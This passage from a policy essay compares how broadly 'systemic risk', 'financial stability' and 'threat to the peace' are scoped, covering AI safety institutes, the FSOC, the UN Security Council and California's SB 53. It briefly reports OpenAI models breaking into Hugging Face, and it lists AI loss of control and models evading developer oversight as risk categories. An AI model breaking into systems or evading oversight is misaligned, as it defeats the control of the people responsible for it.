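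Control (AI systems that act against human interests) and warfare (which covers nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological weapons) fit a catastrophic-risk mandate well. Security, which includes cyber warfare and arms races, nearly fits. The other ten categories are democracy, discrimination, the economy, the environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change and power.

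Some of these risks are far from catastrophic. The economy category includes labour exploitation, and irreversible change includes lasting shifts in cultural norms and human relationships. Harms to non-humans include the creation of AI that can suffer. The governance category covers the risk that AI will prove too complex and fast-moving to regulate well, so if a regulator adopted the whole list, its remit would include its own failings. The 50 sources of risk range from the ability to make pathogens more lethal to advertising-driven business models and the outsourcing of data labelling to low-income countries.

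Part of this breadth comes from the search terms, which covered papers on "societal impact" as well as papers on extinction. Uuk and colleagues also adopted the AI Act's definition of systemic risk but did not sort the harms by whether they were specific to high-impact capabilities. They call the taxonomy purely descriptive, take no position on how plausible any risk is, and list the categories alphabetically. It was a first version based on a rapid review, and many of the documents were not peer-reviewed. The taxonomy is good evidence that academics use the term very loosely, but that is not a reason for legislators to do so.

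Uuk and colleagues also concluded that systemic risks usually build up gradually, like climate change, rather than arriving suddenly. This fits awkwardly with a mandate to prevent catastrophes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) covers both kinds, dividing systemic risks into "decisive" and "accumulative" ones. The accumulative risks include mass unemployment, concentration of power, the erosion of shared knowledge, and "enfeeblement", in which people come to depend on AI.

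There is a reasonable case for putting slow harms beside bioweapons, because a society could lose control of its future gradually and that loss could be just as hard to reverse. In practice, though, an institute cannot find out whether a model is weakening a society by testing that model alone, as it can when checking whether a model helps an amateur grow a virus. *Expert Assessment* (2025) extends the term "systemic risk" to environmental damage from AI, but acknowledges that this usage has no established definition and that the impacts are hard to attribute.

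### One set of precautions for several harms

A broad scope would cost less if the same precautions worked against every harm. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, offer some evidence that they might. They invited 303 experts to judge 27 measures that AI companies could take, and 76 replied. The experts rated each measure against four groups of risks taken from the AI Act:

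- disruption of critical sectors, including by cyberattack;
- negative effects on democratic processes;
- CBRN and other serious risks to public health and safety;
- harmful bias and discrimination.

Recital 110 mentions all four, but it also mentions loss of control, which had no group of its own. Eight months later, working from the same law, the Code's drafters included loss of control among their four specified systemic risks and left out bias.

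Depending on the risk, 70% to 91% of the experts agreed that reporting safety incidents and sharing security information would reduce it. Agreement was 70% to 86% for risk assessments before release and 62% to 87% for outside audits. It varied more for filtering a model's inputs and outputs, from 51% to 84%, perhaps because a filter works only if someone can define what is dangerous.

These results suggest that an institute could add bias or elections to its work without inventing new procedures. However, the researchers asked the experts to assume that the law would require each measure, that companies would carry it out well and that a capable regulator would supervise them. This rules out by assumption the main objection to a broad scope, that a small body with too many tasks will do them badly. Industry was also underrepresented, making up 7.9% of respondents but 17.2% of those invited.

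### The International AI Safety Report changes its scope

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England agreed to support a regular scientific report on advanced AI, with Yoshua Bengio as chair. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It lists six systemic risks: labour market disruption, the research gap between countries, market concentration, environmental damage, privacy and copyright. It classes bias as a malfunction.

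*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) kept the three headings but cut its list of systemic risks to two: labour market impacts and risks to human autonomy.

| Harm | 2025 edition | 2026 edition | Specified systemic risk in the Code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Malicious use | Malicious use | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Malicious use | Malicious use | Yes |
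| Manipulation | Malicious use | Malicious use | Yes |
| Loss of control | Malfunction | Malfunction | Yes |
| Bias | Malfunction | Dropped | No |
| Labour market | Systemic | Systemic | No |
| Privacy, copyright, environment | Systemic | Dropped | No |
| Research gap, market concentration | Systemic | No section of their own | No |
| Human autonomy | No section of its own | Systemic | No |

None of the Code's four specified systemic risks counts as systemic in either edition. In the 2025 edition, the term covered effects of widespread use that went beyond the risks from "capabilities of individual models", whereas under the AI Act a systemic risk must be specific to such capabilities. Bengio and colleagues point out in a footnote to the 2026 edition that the Act uses the term differently. A minister who read both documents could easily think that experts had put job losses in the same legal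 category as bioweapons.

Bengio's foreword attributes the narrower scope to "extensive consultation". The new edition concentrates on "emerging risks", meaning those at the frontier of AI capabilities, and leaves human rights, fairness and privacy to other efforts, including a United Nations scientific panel. The reasoning is that policymakers most need help where the science is least developed. Bias may have been dropped partly because it was so well documented, since the 2025 edition counted biased outputs among the harms already "well established". But that explanation is incomplete, because scams and fake sexual images are also well documented and kept their section.

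The narrowing also left in some mild harms. The section on human autonomy covers weakened critical thinking and loneliness among some people who use AI companion apps. These effects meet the editors' criteria of being new and uncertain, but they are hardly catastrophic.

The UK's AI Security Institute, which had stopped working on bias a year earlier, provides part of the report's secretariat. This is only weak evidence that the British government shaped the change, because the writers had full discretion over the content.

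### The UK institute drops bias

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 mainly to study dangers such as AI-assisted weapons and loss of control. According to the journalist Meyer (2025), it also focused partly on societal risks, including misinformation and bias. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

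Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. Kyle wrote that the new name matched what the public expected of such a body, and that AI capabilities relevant to national security had clearly risen over the previous 18 months. Kyle's department was dealing with bias through other programmes, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies for discrimination.

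Kyle also insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. If they were right, the announcement ended little existing work and mostly ruled out future work. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, specialists including Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected to the shift from safety to national security. The AI Now Institute (2025), a research group that studies AI's social effects, saw the government institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory as a turn towards military uses of AI. It warned that frontier models have cyber vulnerabilities that can themselves threaten national security.

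The critics have a good point that this left a gap. The institute specialises in testing frontier models before release, and Kyle did not describe either of the department's other programmes as doing so. Supporters of a body devoted to catastrophes can answer that a small team has to choose, and that it chose the dangers few others in government could examine.

The term "security" can evidently be stretched too, since the institute's new scope also goes beyond catastrophes. Kyle added fraud and child sexual abuse, and created a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office. These crimes are serious, but they are common, and individual cases are not very large in scale. A scam that empties one pensioner's account is now closer to the institute's remit than software that wrongly rejects thousands of job applicants.

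### The US institute gets two new names

In the United States, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* gave the reason that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", but gave no example of censorship by the institute. It directed the new centre to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

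Carvao (2025) saw the renaming as a real change of priorities, away from long-term risk and public accountability and towards speed and global competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, read it as the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". The centre's later work mostly supports MacKenzie's reading. By May 2026, according to CAISI's announcement of new testing agreements, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. However, it had renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect Commerce Secretary Lutnick's directives, and he had also given it tasks with little connection to safety, such as tracking international competition in AI and opposing "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology.

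Lutnick's instructions could also bring speech back into the centre's remit, because they require it to look for "malign foreign influence" in rival countries' AI systems. An official who checked whether a Chinese chatbot repeated Beijing's view of Taiwan would be assessing political content, which people who fear overreach wanted safety bodies to avoid.

The word "demonstrable" could leave catastrophic risks outside the centre's mission. Loss of control is not among the statement's examples, and it is hard to demonstrate before it happens. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, called the incident a loss of control that showed the urgency of the centre's mission, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He was evidently reading the mission more broadly than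 Lutnick had written it.

The centre's independence has changed more than its formal scope. By October 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

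### What the two institutes do in 2026

Both institutes now concentrate on testing frontier models for dangers to national security, but the British one is much larger. In July 2026 it had almost six times the American centre's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. It had tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models and found vulnerabilities that the companies then listed in their safety documents. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government promised it another £120 million in October, citing cyber and biological threats. It is also working with Britain's cyber security agency on how to contain AI agents that cause incidents.

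Neither institute can force a company to act, so a change in its scope matters less than a change in the AI Office's scope, which can lead to fines. The British institute also needs the US government's cooperation to test new American models. The Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from examining these models, and the institute resumed this work only in October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute said the government's October plans contained "no new regulatory power".

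### Scope without a statute

Kyle and Lutnick could act so quickly because no statute defined what either institute was for. The British institute is part of the technology department, and Kyle mentions in his letter to the committee that he instructed it to test models of every origin, open or closed. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* notes that the American centre "lacks a formal authorization from Congress". Within four months, both governments had narrowed the scope of their safety bodies without a vote. The European Commission cannot narrow the AI Act's definition of systemic risk in this way.

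People who feared that safety institutes would police speech got the change they wanted when bias and misinformation were dropped from both remits, but a later minister could restore those topics to either one just as quickly. Work on catastrophic risks is no better protected. In April 2026 the White House removed the American centre's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days, and in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer.

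MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reports that Obernolte has proposed putting the centre into law, arguing that it is "unhealthy" for each administration to "spin up a brand-new agency". The House science committee unanimously approved the bill in June 2026. It would provide $20 million a year, twice the centre's 2026 budget, though Obernolte thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million. A broader draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would have the centre write voluntary standards for "AI security", evaluate AI systems and monitor progress.

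A statute would make it harder for a commerce secretary to close the centre or change its purpose. But if legislators wrote only "security" or "safety", officials could still decide whether fraud, political bias or loss of control was covered. To prevent this, Congress would have to name the harms in the text, and the centre might then lack authority over a danger nobody had thought to list.

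## What happened to broad terms in finance and at the UN Security Council

People who fear overreach expect officials to use a broad risk term for more and more purposes. AI law is too new to show whether they are right, since the AI Office has had enforcement powers for only four months. Two other bodies have longer records. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of US financial regulators, has worked since 2010 with the phrase "threat to the financial stability of the United States". The UN Security Council has worked since 1946 with "threat to the peace". The drafters defined neither phrase.

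### Four companies under the Oversight Council

Congress created the Oversight Council in the Dodd-Frank Act, after failing insurers and investment banks deepened the 2008 financial crisis. Its ten voting members are the Treasury Secretary, who chairs it, the heads of eight federal regulators and an insurance expert. The Council can place a nonbank financial company, such as an insurer, under the Federal Reserve's supervision if the company's "material financial distress" could threaten financial stability. The company then faces stricter rules on capital, liquidity and risk management. Congress listed ten factors to consider, including a company's debts and its links to large banks, but also let the Council consider any other "risk-related factors" it thinks appropriate.

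The Oversight Council designated four companies as "systemically important financial institutions" (SIFIs) in 2013 and 2014. They resisted the label, which they said put them at a disadvantage against competitors. Prudential, an insurer, estimated its extra compliance costs at $135 million a year, according to Kress's *The Last SIFI*. Three of the four shrank, although AIG had done most of its restructuring before its designation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *After Prudential, Are There Any Systemically Important Nonbanks?*

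| Company | Designated | What the company did | How the designation ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Capital | 2013 | Sold $272 billion of assets between 2012 and 2016 | Oversight Council removed it in June 2016 |
| AIG | 2013 | Shrank by about 10% after designation | Oversight Council removed it in 2017 |
| Prudential | 2013 | Grew by 17% | Oversight Council removed it in October 2018 |
| MetLife | 2014 | Spun off about $220 billion of assets in 2017 | A court overturned it in 2016; the Council dropped its appeal in 2018 |

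Even at its most active, the Oversight Council used its power sparingly. In 2018 the Congressional Research Service counted 13 nonbank financial firms with more than $250 billion in assets, the size at which a bank automatically comes under stricter rules. The Council had designated only three of them.

### Why MetLife won

MetLife, a life insurer, learned in July 2013 that the Oversight Council was considering it for designation. The Council had already completed two stages of analysis in secret. MetLife met officials 12 times and submitted more than 21,000 pages, but in December 2014 the Council voted 9–1 to designate it, and MetLife sued.

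Under the Dodd-Frank Act, a court may overturn a designation only if it is "arbitrary and capricious", a test that favours the agency. Fifteen law professors argued in the *MetLife v FSOC AMICUS Brief of 15 LawProfs* (2015) that the Oversight Council easily passed it. The judge, Collyer (2016), in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, disagreed for three reasons:

- In its 2012 guidance, the Council had promised to examine how vulnerable a company was to distress, looking at its debts, its reliance on short-term funding and how closely other regulators watched it. For MetLife, it simply assumed distress and examined only the effects.
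- The Council had written that a threat existed only if the disruption would do "significant damage" to the broader economy. It then added up what others had at stake with MetLife, including $30.6 billion of securities whose holders "could sustain losses". It never estimated the actual losses or explained how they would damage the economy.
- The Council refused to consider what the designation would cost MetLife. Collyer relied on a 2015 Supreme Court ruling that an agency told to regulate where "appropriate" cannot ignore cost. She added that billions of dollars in new costs might make the company more likely to fail.

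MetLife wanted the Oversight Council to subtract $48.7 billion of collateral from the potential losses. Collateral here means assets that lenders could keep if the company did not pay. The Council replied that lenders would sell these assets in a hurry, pushing prices down and hurting other firms that held similar ones. Losses can spread this way, but the Council did not estimate the effect, so nobody could tell whether the damage would be significant.

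Collyer did not narrow the phrase "threat to the financial stability of the United States". She wrote that it was open to many interpretations, and she rejected MetLife's argument that its foreign business put it outside the law. The Oversight Council lost on the first two points because it had published its own definitions and then departed from them without admitting it. If it had published nothing, MetLife would have had only the argument about cost. Published guidance can therefore protect companies even when it is not very strict, as long as a court will hold the agency to it.

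No higher court ruled on this reasoning. In April 2017 President Trump ordered a review of designations and told the Treasury Secretary not to vote for new ones in the meantime, except in an emergency (Dechert, *And Then There Was One*, 2017). The appeals court paused the case, and the Oversight Council dropped it in January 2018.

### How the other designations ended

With GE Capital, the process worked roughly as its designers intended. The company sold much of its business and cut its reliance on risky short-term funding, and the Financial Stability Oversight Council removed the designation while President Obama was still in office. AIG's release divided the Council. In the members' views the Council published, one member called the criteria for designation "weak" and complained that keeping AIG on the list would brand it "with a scarlet letter" because of its history.

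Prudential's case is the best evidence for people who fear loopholes. Kress points out that Prudential's derivatives had grown by 37% since 2013 and its repurchase agreements, a form of short-term borrowing, by 45%. By one common measure, its likely capital shortfall in a market crash was the third largest of any US financial company. The Oversight Council concluded that its earlier members had overestimated how many customers would cash in their policies in a crisis, and so how many assets Prudential would have to sell. It did not claim that Prudential had become smaller.

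Kress argues that this was illegal because the Council had committed in 2012 to focus on what had changed since the last review. He thinks it repeated the mistake that lost it the MetLife case. The Council could point to some changes, including lower debt relative to the company's size, smaller exposures to the largest banks and a New Jersey law that let the state supervise the whole insurance group. Kress replies that New Jersey could monitor the group but had no clear power to set capital rules for it.

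No court decided who was right. A designated company has a strong incentive to sue, but the public probably can't, and a competitor would gain too little to bother. Court review in this system is therefore much better at preventing overreach than at preventing a regulator from giving up too early.

### New guidance with each administration

Congress has not changed the phrase "threat to the financial stability of the United States", but the Oversight Council has revised how it interprets the phrase, and what it must prove, under successive administrations. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) compares the versions.

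| Guidance | Damage that counts | Likelihood that the company gets into distress | Costs of designation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | "Significant damage" to the economy | Promised, but skipped for MetLife | Not weighed |
| 2019 | "Severe damage" to the economy | Assessed | Weighed |
| 2023 | Events that could "substantially impair" the financial system's support for the economy | No assessment required | No weighing required |
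| Proposed, March 2026 | "Severe damage" to the economy | Assessed | Weighed, including effects on growth |

Under the 2019 and 2026 versions, the Oversight Council would also first ask existing regulators to deal with a risky practice across the whole market, and would consider designating a company only if that failed. Under the 2026 proposal, a company would usually get 180 days to fix a problem before the Council began an in-depth review. The proposal would drop "destabilizing activities", a category of risk added in 2023, on the grounds that nobody had clearly defined it and the reasoning behind it was circular.

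The Biden administration's loosening in 2023 led to no designations. The Council of Inspectors General on Financial Oversight's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) reports that the Oversight Council's designations committee did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024, although its charter required quarterly meetings. The Oversight Council said this was because it had selected no company for designation. The auditors suggested changing the charter.

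### Climate change enters and leaves financial stability

The Oversight Council did expand its subject matter in October 2021. Responding to an order from President Biden, it identified climate change as a threat to financial stability for the first time, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Identifies Climate Change*. Floods and fires can destroy the property that secures loans, and a sudden move away from fossil fuels could make some investments worthless. These risks are very different from the failures of insurers and investment banks in 2008.

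The change had little legal effect. American Action Forum's *FSOC Recognizes Climate Change as an Emerging Threat to the Financial System* noted at the time that the Council's climate recommendations had no legal force. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, the Council mostly advises other regulators, and it had used its formal power to recommend new rules to them only once in 15 years, for money market funds in 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025). Two climate committees kept the subject on the agenda. In September 2025 the Council, by then under Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, abolished both, according to its record of the meeting. Bessent said this would let it concentrate on "core financial stability issues", Bloomberg Government's *US Treasury Scraps Financial Oversight Groups on Climate Risk* (2025) reported.

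Three months later Bessent broadened the term himself. In his letter opening the Financial Stability Oversight Council's *2025 Annual Report* (2025), he noted that the Dodd-Frank Act never defined "financial stability" and argued that it also depended on economic growth and economic security. On this view, a regulation that slows growth can undermine financial stability. ABA Banking Journal's *Financial stability council to focus on regulatory burden, economic security* (2025) called this an "expanded view" of the term. The March proposal would bring this view into the guidance by adding obstacles to growth to the list of vulnerabilities.

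Bessent used a broad term to argue for less regulation, whereas the usual fear is that such terms lead to overreach. Because the term was undefined, one administration could apply it to climate change and the next to the burden of regulation. An AI regulator could similarly decide that slow adoption of AI is a risk to society, or that strict safety rules weaken national security by helping foreign rivals.

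The 2026 proposal was still unfinished in the autumn. The Council said in July that it was working to complete the guidance, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026), and Newsroom America's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026) mentions no vote on it at the September meeting. Members at that meeting heard about fraud against households, another subject one would not have predicted from the 2008 crisis. If the Council adopts the proposal, the guidance will be harder to reverse quietly, because the methods for judging risk will move into an appendix that the Council has promised not to change without public comment. The 2023 version kept them in a separate document that the Council could depart from more easily.

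### "Threat to the peace"

Under Article 39 of the UN Charter, the Security Council decides whether there is a "threat to the peace, breach of the peace, or act of aggression". If it finds one, it may impose sanctions or authorise military force, and all UN member states must carry out its binding decisions. A resolution needs votes from nine of the Council's 15 members, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it.

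When the UN Charter's drafters wrote "threat to the peace", they were thinking mainly of one state attacking another. The Security Council rarely agreed to go further during the Cold War, and it imposed mandatory sanctions on only two countries, Rhodesia in 1966 and South Africa in 1977. Both cases already broadened the phrase's meaning, because the Council was responding partly to how white-minority governments ruled their own populations.

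The phrase widened quickly after the Cold War:

- Civil war: in 1992 the Security Council found that the "magnitude of the human tragedy" in Somalia was a threat to the peace and authorised force to protect aid deliveries. A year earlier, when Iraq was attacking its Kurdish population, it had still relied on refugees crossing the border.
- Terrorism: in 1992 it imposed sanctions on Libya, which had refused to hand over suspects in the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it required every state to criminalise the financing of terrorism and freeze terrorists' assets, with no end date.
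- Weapons: in 2004 it required all states to adopt laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other private groups.
- Disease: in September 2014 it declared that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was a threat to international peace and security.

The 2004 resolution is a good argument for broad wording. The main weapons treaties dealt mostly with governments, and negotiating a new treaty on private groups could have taken many years. The Security Council used a broad term to close this gap, which almost everyone concerned with catastrophic risk would want closed. Critics objected that 15 governments were writing laws for all the others, a power that the Charter does not clearly give them.

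The Ebola resolution went further in subject matter but had much less effect. The Security Council did not invoke its binding powers and only called on states to lift travel restrictions and send doctors and supplies. Six years later, it described the COVID-19 pandemic only as "likely to endanger" international peace, a weaker phrase from the part of the Charter on settling disputes peacefully. Calling Ebola a threat to the peace evidently did not commit the Council to saying the same of COVID-19, a much larger outbreak.

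The clearest failure was over climate change. In December 2021 Ireland and Niger proposed that the UN treat the security effects of climate change as a central part of preventing conflicts. Twelve members voted in favour and China abstained, but India voted against and Russia vetoed the proposal. It contained no sanctions, but opponents argued that climate policy belonged in the UN climate negotiations, where every country has a seat. Supporters replied that drought was already worsening conflicts, particularly in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara.

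### Who reviews the Security Council

No court has a general power to overturn the Security Council's decisions. The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, acknowledged in 1971 that it had no such power over UN bodies. Libya tried to challenge the Lockerbie measures there, but in 1992 the Court refused to give it temporary protection against them. The parties dropped the case in 2003, so the Court never decided whether Libya's conduct was a threat to the peace.

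In 1995, Duško Tadić, the first defendant at the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, argued that the Security Council had no power to create the tribunal. The appeals judges rejected his claim. They held that the Council must stay within the purposes and principles of the UN Charter, but described a "threat to the peace" as more of a political concept than a legal one. They also accepted that the term could include civil wars, partly because the Council had repeatedly treated civil wars as threats to the peace and UN members had gone along with it. Using a term more broadly can therefore help justify the broader meaning in law.

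Courts have had more influence over how governments carry out the Security Council's decisions. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the EU measure that froze the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman on the Council's terrorism list, because he had not been told the evidence against him or given a fair hearing. The Court did not review the Council's own decision, but the following year the Council created an ombudsperson to examine requests for removal from the list, which suggests that indirect pressure can work. However, the ombudsperson has no say over what counts as a threat to the peace.

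### What stopped each expansion

| Use of the broad term | What limited it | How lasting the limit was |
|---|---|---|
| Designating MetLife | A court, enforcing the Oversight Council's own guidance and requiring it to consider cost | The Council could change its guidance, but had to explain why |
| Designating Prudential | New appointees after an election | Another election could reverse it |
| Climate change in finance | Weak powers, then new leadership | Another election could reverse it |
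| Civil war and terrorism at the Security Council | Little, apart from the need for votes; courts reviewed how governments carried out some measures | The wider meaning has remained |
| Ebola at the Security Council | The Council chose not to use binding measures | It could choose differently next time |
| Climate change at the Security Council | Russia's veto | Lasts as long as a permanent member objects |

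A veto is the most reliable way to stop an expansion, but it can just as easily block measures that nearly everyone else considers necessary. The Treasury Secretary also has a kind of veto, because no designation can pass without the Secretary's vote. Elections can both correct overreach and create loopholes, as the disagreement over Prudential illustrates. A duty to weigh costs is more selective, but it suits dangers with known costs better than a rare catastrophe whose probability nobody can estimate. A company could use such a duty to resist expensive precautions against an engineered pandemic until the regulator had a convincing estimate of the risk.

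Proposals for an international AI body differ in which of these limits they include. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, suggests an authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The authority would inspect AI projects above a certain level of capability or computing power. It would concentrate on existential risk and leave individual countries to decide what an AI may say. This would limit its subject matter from the start, but the post proposes no court to enforce the limit.

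*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify countries whose own AI rules meet its standards. Certified countries would refuse to trade in certain AI products and materials with countries that did not meet the standards. National governments would still license and punish companies, so companies could go to their national courts, but those courts could not change the international standards. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti, Bilge and colleagues, 2024), a plan for preventing the development of superintelligence, includes an international tribunal. The tribunal would come closest to the protection that MetLife had, provided that it can rule on the organisation's mandate and companies can bring cases.

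The IAEA's board reports serious breaches to the Security Council, and a similar AI body would probably do the same. The United States and China, the countries with the most advanced AI companies, could then each veto enforcement against themselves. The veto would protect them from an AI body that wanted to police speech, but also from one that had found a dangerous model. Voters in any one country would have influence only through their government.

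### How far the two cases reach

The Oversight Council went from four designated companies to none within four years of its last designation, while the Security Council, whose phrase was equally undefined, created two sanctions regimes during the Cold War and about 30 in total. These cases show that a broad term does not always expand and that institutions do not always hold it back, but they don't show how often either happens.

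The two councils are also imperfect models for the AI Office. Their members answer to political leaders and vote on each decision, so a change of government or an objection from a great power can quickly stop an expansion. The AI Office can build up interpretations through many small exchanges with companies, without a vote on any of them. However, the AI Act defines systemic risk, while the two councils started with undefined phrases. The EU courts can also review the Commission's binding decisions.

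Hacker and colleagues cite Palumbo's concern that the EU's digital laws lack the relatively explicit mandates and indicators that regulators of financial systemic risk have. The Oversight Council's record makes the contrast less sharp. The Council had a list of statutory factors and decades of research on bank failures, but its members still disagreed about whether the largest American insurer was a threat.

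Both cases are well known because people fought over them, which probably makes broad terms look more troublesome than they usually are. The Oversight Council also designates payment and clearing systems, which move money and settle trades between banks, under a similarly broad standard, systemic importance. According to the Congressional Research Service, the number with that status has stayed at eight since 2012, through every change of administration.

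## Laws that define catastrophe by numbers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, concerns only catastrophic risk, which it defines by a count of casualties, a sum of money and a short list of causes. By contrast, the phrases "threat to the peace" and "threat to the financial stability of the United States" contain no numbers. New York and Illinois have enacted laws similar to California's, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Most other state AI laws and proposals deal with bias, discrimination or consumer deception, as Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* notes, so American states have tended to put catastrophes and everyday harms in separate statutes.

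### The parts of California's definition

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk has to meet all of these conditions:

- The risk is "foreseeable and material", and the developer's work with the model would "materially contribute" to the harm.
- The harm is the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it.
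- The harm arises from a single incident.
- In that incident, the model gives expert-level help with making or releasing a CBRN weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft.

These causes correspond to three of the Code's four specified systemic risks. Harmful manipulation is missing.

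The definition excludes some risks that would otherwise qualify. Lawful activity of the federal government does not count, so a lawful military operation that used a frontier model would be excluded no matter how many people it killed. Harm from a combination of programs does not count unless the frontier model materially contributed to it. A fall in share prices is not property damage, so most of the cost of a market crash does not count.

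Under SB 53, information does not count toward catastrophic risk if people can find it in much the same form outside a foundation model, the law's term for a broadly trained model with many uses. This excludes instructions for making a toxin that already appear in a textbook, but not instructions that only last year's chatbots supply. Companies therefore have a fixed baseline, which the AI Act's definition lacks, so a danger stays within California's definition even after older models pose it too.

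SB 53 applies to "frontier models", which took more than 10^26 operations to train, the same threshold as in the 2023 executive order. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the most duties. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and publish summaries of their risk assessments. The state Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation, but the law gives no official the power to make a company change or withdraw a model. The law defines the size of a catastrophe precisely, but each company decides which capabilities would signal a catastrophic risk and how close its model is to causing a catastrophe.

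### The vetoed bill and New York's version

SB 53 followed SB 1047, a more ambitious bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. The legislature passed that bill in 2024, but Newsom vetoed it.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | "Mass casualties", with no number, or at least $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Same as SB 53 |
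| Listed causes | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; crimes by models with limited human oversight; other grave harms of comparable severity | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes by models without meaningful oversight; evading control | Same as SB 53 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties for those earning over $500 million a year | Same as SB 53 |
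| Who can change the definition of harm | The legislature | The legislature | The legislature |
| Who can change which models are covered | A state body, from 2027 | The legislature, after yearly advice from the Department of Technology | The legislature, after yearly advice from a new state office |

The last item on SB 1047's list of causes left the definition open by including other harms of "comparable severity". An official could have used it to cover a danger nobody had thought of, or to argue that wrecking an election was as grave as a mass-casualty attack. SB 53 has no such item.

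In his veto message, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones might prove "equally or even more dangerous". A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold. Legislators wrote in its findings that smaller companies' models might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that new legislation might then be necessary. The protein model ESM3 is well outside SB 53's scope. Its largest version used about a hundredth of the computation needed to meet the threshold, and its range of tasks is probably too narrow for it to count as a foundation model.

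New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) was looser at first. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained in a memorandum that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature then replaced its definition of harm with California's. It also changed the test for which companies count as large from spending (more than $5 million on one model and $100 million in total) to revenue, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). A start-up that spends heavily on training but earns little would have counted as a large developer under the original test but does not now. Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according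 to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

Officials in the two states have different powers. California's Department of Technology can recommend new definitions of the covered models and developers, but SB 53 does not direct it to review the definition of "catastrophic risk". Under the amended text from the New York State Senate (2026), the new office may write rules to implement the law and consider extra reporting requirements. It could require companies to disclose more, and perhaps clarify a phrase like "single incident", but it could not add elections to the list of causes. Another bill in the New York State Senate would give officials more discretion by having the office revise its rules every year to reflect changes in the "scientific understanding of catastrophic risk".

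### Harms outside the definition

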